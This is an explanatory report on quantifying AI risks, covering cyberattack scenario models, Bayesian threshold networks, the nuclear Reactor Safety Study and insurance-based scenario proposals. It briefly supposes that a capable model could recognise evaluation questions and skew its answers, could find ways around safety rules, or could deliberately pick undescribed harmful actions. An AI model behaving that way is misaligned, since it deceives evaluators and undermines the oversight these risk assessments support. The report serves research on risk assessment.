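Murray and colleagues compared the estimates of simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The two groups agreed much less on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if all three quantities were 70% lower, the total would be only 2.7% of the human figure. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same difference applies to the other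 scenarios, eight of the nine models give a lower risk than human experts would estimate.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, mainly about quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A small share of very high values pulled their average total above the range that contained the middle half of the results. Some answers were hard to explain. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

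An expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to give a wider range. To check whether experts did this, the researchers correlated the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from the group's average. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. Their confidence may have been justified, since the group could be wrong.

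The simulated experts made a different error, sometimes giving a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks as well as all the easier ones. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because five roles played by the same AI model share its training and probably many of its mistakes.

In an earlier test, the simulated experts' answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on whether Cybench or BountyBench was used to measure the AI's ability. The method was consistent across the two benchmarks, but it could still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of using an AI model to judge the dangers of AI. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and skew its answers.

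Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They suggest using relative comparisons instead, for example to choose which risks to address first. Even these comparisons need care, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges made two of the estimated decreases larger.

### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

AI companies' capability thresholds are mostly yes-or-no tests with vague terms such as "meaningful" help for attackers. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to calculate probabilistic thresholds that change with new evidence.

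A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each node has a few possible states, and each state has a probability for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing that includes how well AI writes, how well filters work and whether an employee opens a malicious email. The table shows a smaller version with fictional figures.

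| Email | Company's filter | Chance that an employee opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strong | 2% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 10% |
| Convincing | Strong | 10% |
| Convincing | Weak | 40% |

If 30% of malicious emails are convincing and 80% of companies have strong filters, employees open 7.3% of the emails. Now suppose tests show that a new AI model writes well enough to make 90% of malicious emails convincing. The network's estimate rises to 14.8%. If a regulator had set the threshold at 10%, the new model would cross it. Giving every company a strong filter would bring the figure down to 9.2%, just below the threshold.

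An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from an effect to its likely cause. In the original situation, 30% of malicious emails were convincing, but 66% of those that employees opened were. An investigator who knows only that an employee opened a malicious email can therefore infer that it was probably convincing.

The probabilities can come from tests of AI models, incident data, research or experts. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in emails that an AI system had researched and written, while 12% did in traditional attacks. Other data are harder to use. The number of recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the increase doesn't show how many of the additional attacks involved AI. Security companies may also exaggerate threats that their products address.

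Where data are scarce, modellers can enter an expert's opinion into the network as a small data set. Suppose an expert thinks that employees open 20% of a certain kind of email, and the modellers count this opinion as 50 observed emails, 10 of them opened. If employees then open 15 of 50 real emails, the combined estimate is (10 + 15) ÷ 100 = 25%. Jackson and colleagues suggest basing the weight of an opinion on the expert's confidence. This could give overconfident experts the most weight unless the modellers also test the experts' accuracy.

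The scenario method also uses a Bayesian network for its calculations, but a simpler one that follows the steps of a single attack. The table compares the two proposals.

| | Scenario method (Murray and colleagues) | Threshold network (Jackson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One attacker, target and type of attack per model, divided into steps | Capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences, linked by their influence on each other |
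| Data needed | Baseline without AI, benchmark results, and estimates for each factor at several levels of AI ability | Probabilities for every combination of influences on a node, updated regularly |
| Output | A range for expected damage per year | The probability that a risk is, for example, "high" or "intolerable" |
| Progress | Nine models with estimates | An illustrative network without a full set of estimates |

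The scenario method is more useful for comparing the costs and benefits of a safeguard, because its result is in dollars. The threshold network is better for showing how defences and AI capabilities interact, but it can quickly become too large to fill in. A node with ten influences, each with two states, needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as better attacks leading to better defences, which then change the attacks.

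Someone still has to decide which probability is too high, and Jackson and colleagues regard this as a question for society rather than statistics. They also found no standard method for turning an AI model's test results into the probabilities used in a network.

### Problems identified at the 2026 workshop

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the findings of a workshop with 22 experts. People who developed both methods helped write the report, so it is not an independent review, but they had good reason to know the methods' weak points. The report covers catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, but not risks such as bias and unemployment.

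One weak point is dependence between parameters. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modellers can add a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, but they then have to estimate its effects too. A very detailed model can look precise while depending heavily on guesses. The experts saw the difficulty of handling dependence as an argument for models with fewer parameters.

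Once AI models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores can't rise much further, and neither can a risk estimate based on those scores. The workshop's participants favoured tests designed for specific attacks, and also welcomed open-ended ones such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. But each new benchmark needs new expert estimates, which take weeks of work.

The baseline without AI is disappearing as well, because attackers now use AI in ways that investigators can't easily detect. Suppose the true baseline in the worked example is $2 million, but the modellers measure $4 million because some attackers already use AI. The increase to $5.4 million will look like 35% when it is really 170%.

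Researchers may eventually have to measure the difference by experiment. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a human uplift study of this kind. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests looking for other signs of AI use, such as AI-written code in malware, discussions on criminal forums and changes in the labour market for fraud. These signs could help show how much AI use a supposed baseline already includes.

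Coverage is a problem even in cybersecurity, where past attacks are relatively well documented. Nine scenarios leave out many kinds of attack, including self-spreading worms that destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* develops a separate model for that threat and notes how few such models exist. The workshop's participants concluded that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is above a limit, but not that it is below one. If the scenarios in a model add up to $5.4 million a year and the limit is $10 million, unmodelled scenarios could still push the total over the limit.

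Coverage is worse for loss of control, which has few past cases to draw on. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers say they are taking a more qualitative approach to this risk.

A model can also leave out large losses within a scenario. Murray and colleagues ask experts about average damage, and acknowledge that this probably understates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. They recommend modelling those losses separately.

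### Ways to check a model

The hardest problem is checking whether a model is right. An insurer can compare its flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened. Participants in the workshop suggested several partial checks but no full solution.

Modellers can change each input and see whether the conclusion changes. If the same safeguard is the most useful across all plausible values, a company can choose it without knowing the exact risk. Modellers can also build several models with different assumptions. Two models might estimate the expected damage at $3 million and $30 million but both show that better backups would help more than staff training. This shared result is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or data. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, but AI risk models don't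 have such a track record yet.

Researchers can test parts of a model even if they can't test the whole. For example, a model might predict that AI raises novices' chance of completing one step from 40% to 50%, and an uplift study could check that figure. With 100 people in each group, however, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the study would have to be fairly large. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such studies begin.

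Jackson and colleagues also recommend keeping a list of the assumptions and evidence behind each estimate. The modellers would then review an estimate whenever a new AI model or an unfamiliar attack affects it, instead of waiting for an annual update. Some participants wanted AI developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models. They agreed that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer that also pays it for other services.

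Some predictions can be compared with real crime. One of the ransomware models predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If no such increase appears, that would be evidence against the model, although better defences or effective safeguards on AI could also explain it. An increase would be hard to attribute to AI, because criminals' methods and AI models are changing at the same time.

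## The case for and against putting numbers on AI risks

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to estimate probabilities and amounts of harm wherever they can. ISO 31000 permits numbers but warns that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe. It suggests combining several techniques in such cases. Some critics argue that certain harms should not be put on a numerical scale at all.

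One example illustrates most of the dispute. Suppose a city's water company wants an AI agent to run its treatment works and billing. The agent would set the dose of chlorine used to kill germs in the water and decide which customers to cut off for not paying.

### What numbers make possible

Putting numbers on a risk can help people see what they disagree about. Two engineers might both call it "unlikely" that the agent will send out unsafe water, although one means a 0.1% chance per year and the other 5%. When they break their estimates into steps, they find that both put the chance of a faulty sensor misleading the agent at 10%. They disagree only about how often staff would miss the mistake, which the first engineer puts at 1% and the second at 50%. People can also agree on the final figure but disagree about the steps. An engineer who put the first step at 1% and the second at 10% would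 also arrive at 0.1%, so the company has to keep the estimate for each step as well as the result.

The engineers can now test the step they disagree about. Suppose the company stages 20 false readings and staff miss three. The first engineer expected almost no misses and the second expected about ten, so both should revise their estimates. If they settle on 15%, the chance of unsafe water is 10% × 15% = 1.5% a year. Touzet and colleagues say one advantage of numbers is that analysts can compare them with experiments, incidents and forecasts and then improve them. As with the models of cyberattacks, this works much better for single steps than for whole catastrophes.

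The company can also use numbers to choose between safeguards. If unsafe water would cost €10 million, the expected loss is €150,000 a year. A second sensor that also fails 10% of the time, independently of the first, would cut the chance of both failing to 1% and save €135,000 a year. Training that halved the number of missed errors would save €75,000. If the two cost the same, the sensor looks like the better purchase, but this depends on the sensors failing independently. If dirt in the water makes the second sensor fail half the times the first one does, it also saves only €75,000. A team that ranked the safeguards in words could also wrongly assume independence, and would have more trouble seeing how much that assumption mattered.

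Finally, a number gives a limit a definite meaning. The company can keep arguing about whether a risk is "unacceptable", but 1.5% is clearly above a limit of 1%. The first engineer's original estimate of 0.1% would have passed, though, so a regulator that sets a numerical limit also has to check the estimates. Otherwise the limit will favour companies with optimistic engineers.

### The main objections

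Analysts can give a probability only to an event that somebody has described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the central problem with frontier AI, because nobody has a list of what it could do comparable to the one doctors have for drugs. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs.

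Numerical estimates cover only the risks on the list, as do ratings in words. But numbers carry an extra danger because people add them up. A reader who sees "total risk: 3% a year" may take it for the whole risk, while few would make that mistake with a page of separate "lows" and "mediums". A company can reduce this danger by labelling its total as the risk from the scenarios it has examined.

Another objection is that AI risks have no base rates, meaning records of how often similar events have happened. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, writes that insurers also lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and proposes an incident database. Until such data exist, analysts can give a range instead of a single figure, but a range doesn't show what it is based on.

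The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has long argued that analysts should therefore report the strength of their knowledge alongside the probability. Knowledge is weak if the assumptions are crude, the data are scarce or unreliable, the experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. Suppose the water company estimates a 1% chance of failure for both a pump and the AI agent. The estimate for the pump comes from 100 failures in 10,000 trials, while the estimate for the agent is a guess that the company trusts about as much as it would trust a record of one failure in 100 trials. If each then fails once in ten new trials, the estimate for the pump stays at about 1% (101 ÷ 10,010), but the estimate for the agent rises to 1.8% (2 ÷ 110). The company therefore had much more reason to test the agent before relying on it, even though both estimates started at 1%.

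A strength-of-knowledge rating is itself a judgement, usually expressed in words, and often comes from the same experts who supplied the probability. Overconfident experts may overrate both. The rating is still useful to a manager because it can help distinguish two risks that have the same probability but are not equally well understood.

Numbers may also draw attention away from harms that are hard to measure. The models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, estimate financial losses but not deaths. The water company could easily estimate the cost of repairs and fines, and overlook customers who no longer trust the water. But quantification can also widen the range of harms people consider. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to calculate thyroid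 damage, land contamination, delayed cancers and genetic defects systematically. They added that these harms may not have been prominent among the study's findings, so part of the problem there was how the findings were presented.

The objection from rights is harder to answer with better data. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has criticised managing risks to fundamental rights as if they were ordinary safety risks. A right is supposed to protect people even when violating it would benefit others more. If the agent cut off one ethnic group more readily than others, the company couldn't justify this by showing that doing so saved €1 million.

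This is a good argument against converting discrimination into euros, but not against counting it. If the agent wrongly disconnects 2% of customers in one district and 0.5% elsewhere, those figures may be the best evidence that it discriminates. Courts also weigh many rights against other interests when they decide whether a restriction is proportionate, and they don't need a common unit to do so. The company can therefore measure how often a violation happens and describe how serious it is in words.

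### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

Both sides can find support in the history of nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, in 1972 to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. No such accident had happened at an American power plant. Some officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page on the project's history, *Reactor Safety Study*. The work took three years and cost $3 million.

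In 1975, Rasmussen's team published an estimate that a given reactor's core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting each year. For 100 reactors, the team estimated that an accident would quickly kill at least 1,000 people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis and colleagues found the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". The original team had too little data, used some faulty statistics and dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, like the water company's two dirty sensors. It had also overstated the risk in some ways, for example by giving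 no credit for the ability of staff to improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

Lewis and colleagues were just as critical of the study's presentation. Reviewers could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end, so the work was difficult to check. Most policymakers read only the executive summary, which did not sufficiently emphasise the uncertainties or show the full consequences of an accident. Some people then misused the study to judge whether reactors were acceptable. This is probably the best evidence for the objection that precise numbers mislead. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, also warn against "quantitative bias", the tendency to give figures too much weight because they look precise.

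The NRC accepted the findings and told its staff to be cautious with probabilistic methods. According to the NRC's own history, one of its later directors remembered this as having "a chilling effect". The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of the time, said that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study.

In March 1979, a few months after the review, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. According to Touzet and colleagues, the accident persuaded the industry to use probabilistic methods more widely, because traditional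 analysis had struggled to predict such a combination of failures.

The study was therefore more useful for showing which kinds of accident mattered than for estimating how often one would happen. With 60 to 70 American reactors in operation, its estimate implied only about a 1% chance of a core melt in the three and a half years after publication. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it shows why realistic error bounds would have mattered.

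Nuclear regulators kept using numbers. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that, for someone living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Today the NRC combines probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement.

### How far the nuclear case applies to AI

Lewis and colleagues recommended that, where data are inadequate, analysts map the possible sequences of events and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" what they could only bound. This advice fits AI well. A developer could follow it by modelling the steps of an attack and giving upper and lower limits for the uncertain ones, without publishing a single probability of catastrophe.

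In other respects, AI risk is harder to quantify than reactor risk. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first 100 phishing emails fail will write the next one differently, so a risk model that treats every attempt as identical will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

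One advantage in putting numbers on AI risks is that AI systems are heavily used. A developer whose model answers millions of questions a day can measure a small error that happens once in 100,000 answers. These measurements help estimate the risk of frequent failures, and perhaps of the early steps of rarer ones, but not of a disaster that depends on a new ability or a new kind of attacker.

### Firm guarantees for the worst events

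Touzet and colleagues do not propose relying on probabilities alone. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event they guard against. A reactor's emergency cooling must work after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An airliner must be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off. Banks must estimate their likely losses and also be able to survive fixed scenarios such as a severe recession.

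The use of probabilities varies even within submarine safety. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which is meant to keep submarines watertight, certifies a boat only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. It doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers have still used probabilities to assess risks from new submarine technology, such as fires from lithium-ion batteries.

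For AI, Touzet and colleagues want firm guarantees against the most severe events and probabilities for the rest. The water company could get such a guarantee by fitting a pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose of chlorine, and it would then not need to know how likely the agent is to ask for one. It could use probabilities for less serious problems, such as a day of bad-tasting water.

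But there is no equivalent of the pump for a model that might help someone design a weapon. Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why current AI cannot offer such guarantees. General-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to list the accidents they must withstand, the models may find ways around safety rules, and developers can't directly test for some catastrophes, such as loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI that can be proved safe. No frontier developer could provide that proof today, so requiring it would amount to a ban wherever the requirement applied.

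They also write that the probability of some events "must be zero", which no guarantee can achieve. The rule for airliners covers the loss of one engine, but in January 2009 birds disabled both engines of an airliner that had just left New York. A guarantee covers only the events on its list, so it depends on scoping as much as a probability does.

### Dark Speculation

Carpenter and colleagues try to lengthen the list of possible catastrophes. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". An analyst who relies on records sees only the first group, and may assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible. Carpenter and colleagues call this assumption the Lucretius problem, a term from Nassim Taleb.

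Their method alternates between imagining and pricing:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The agency combines these estimates with those for real events, publishes the result and writes another story.

In one story, a terrorist asks an AI system for a lethal compound that is cheap to make from available ingredients. He produces five vials in a laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars on a winter morning, when nobody notices his gloves and mask. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the authorities close the system. Underwriters can use details like these to price the risk and to see where someone could have stopped the attack, for example at the laboratory.

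The mathematics compares an analyst who uses the method with one who doesn't. Suppose an imagined catastrophe would happen λ times a year and cost ξ each time, and the second analyst has a probability π of thinking of it anyway. On average, that analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is too low by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, suppose known attacks on water systems cost €10 million a year. The underwriters also expect an imagined attack once in 100 years, at a cost of €2 billion. This adds €20 million a year, for a full estimate of €30 million. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of the imagined attack would estimate €15 million on average, which is €15 million too low.

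This calculation treats the underwriters' estimates as correct. If the true rate were once in 1,000 years, the true total would be €12 million, and the analyst who didn't use the method would be closer. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for imagined events can't be checked against real outcomes. They allow for errors in the estimated losses, but assume that these average out to zero.

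One method keeps the people who write risk stories separate from the underwriters who assign them probabilities, so that sceptical underwriters can rate an alarming but implausible story as very unlikely. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If both groups are too anxious, the method could lead a regulator to ban something harmless. Publishing the stories could also help attackers, and a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose an action that nobody had described.

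The story's detail creates another difficulty. The chance of an attack on those exact subway lines on that exact morning is practically zero, so the underwriters have to price a range of similar attacks. If the next story is set on the London Underground, they need to know whether their first estimate already included it, or they will count the same risk twice.

### A proposal modelled on terrorism insurance

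The United States already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. A law passed after the attacks of September 2001 requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Every year the Treasury also sends insurers a hypothetical attack scenario and asks what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI catastrophes.

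In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. Insurers receive the crash coordinates and an assumed length for the cloud outage, up to a week. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole insurance programme.

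The Treasury's model of a fictional attack on Virginia data centres showed a gap in the TRIA programme that Congress can consider without knowing how likely the attack is. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the model produced $14.6 billion in insured losses, 88% of them in a type of cover that the programme was not designed to handle. By late September 2026, both chambers had passed seven-year extensions of the programme but still differed on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

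One objection is that an AI catastrophe, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and set off other catastrophes. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that insurers already have to think about epidemics and cyberattacks, and that much of the damage would be the same whether or not AI was involved. This is a good reply on severity. But AI may mainly change how likely such events are, and in its exercise the Treasury asks insurers for losses, not probabilities.

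An insurer that only calculates the cost of a scenario has no opportunity to call it implausible, which weakens the claim that underwriting would discourage exaggerated fears. An AI version of the terrorism programme would also need probabilities, as *Dark Speculation* recommends, and insurers have much less experience with those. Nobody has been able to compare the terrorism programme's estimates with a real attack, because it has never paid a claim.

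The proposal therefore answers some objections better than others. New scenarios would lengthen the list of hazards but never complete it, and regular estimates from hundreds of insurers would partly make up for missing data on losses. The proposal would do little about harms that nobody insures. If the water company's agent discriminated against some customers, an estimate of property damage and lost business would not include the violation itself.

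### Which decisions need a number

The two sides agree on several points. Touzet and colleagues do not claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and Lewis and colleagues still wanted the method used more after their severe review. Both groups want analysts to describe how the harm would happen and to be open about their uncertainty. They disagree mostly about how much a decision should depend on a weak estimate, and the answer varies with the decision.

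| The water company's decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| May the agent give a dangerous dose of chlorine? | A prohibition, enforced by the pump |
| May it treat ethnic groups differently when it disconnects customers? | A prohibition, with counts to check that the agent obeys it |
| Which hazard should staff investigate first? | An order |
| Which safeguard should the company buy? | Rough numbers for the benefits and costs |
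| How much money should it set aside for an accident? | The size of the loss, and a probability if it wants to compare this with buying insurance |
| Is the risk below the limit of 1% a year? | An upper bound, or a better estimate if the bound is above the limit |

A prohibition makes sense when no likely benefit would justify the harm, or when preventing the harm takes little money or effort. The pump meets the second condition. Someone still has to judge which events are plausible enough to justify a prohibition, because a rule against everything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe would forbid most useful technology.

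Ranking the risks is enough to decide which to look at next, but not to decide how to spend money, because the largest risk may also be the most expensive to reduce. If €100,000 would cut the expected loss from the largest risk by €50,000 a year and from the second largest by €90,000, the company should start with the second.

Checking a risk against a limit often takes less precision than people expect. If every plausible assumption puts the risk between 0.01% and 0.5% a year, it is below a limit of 1%, and the company doesn't need to agree on a best estimate. If the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the company can't tell whether the risk is below the limit. It can then run more tests to narrow the range, or add a safeguard that brings the top of the range below the limit.
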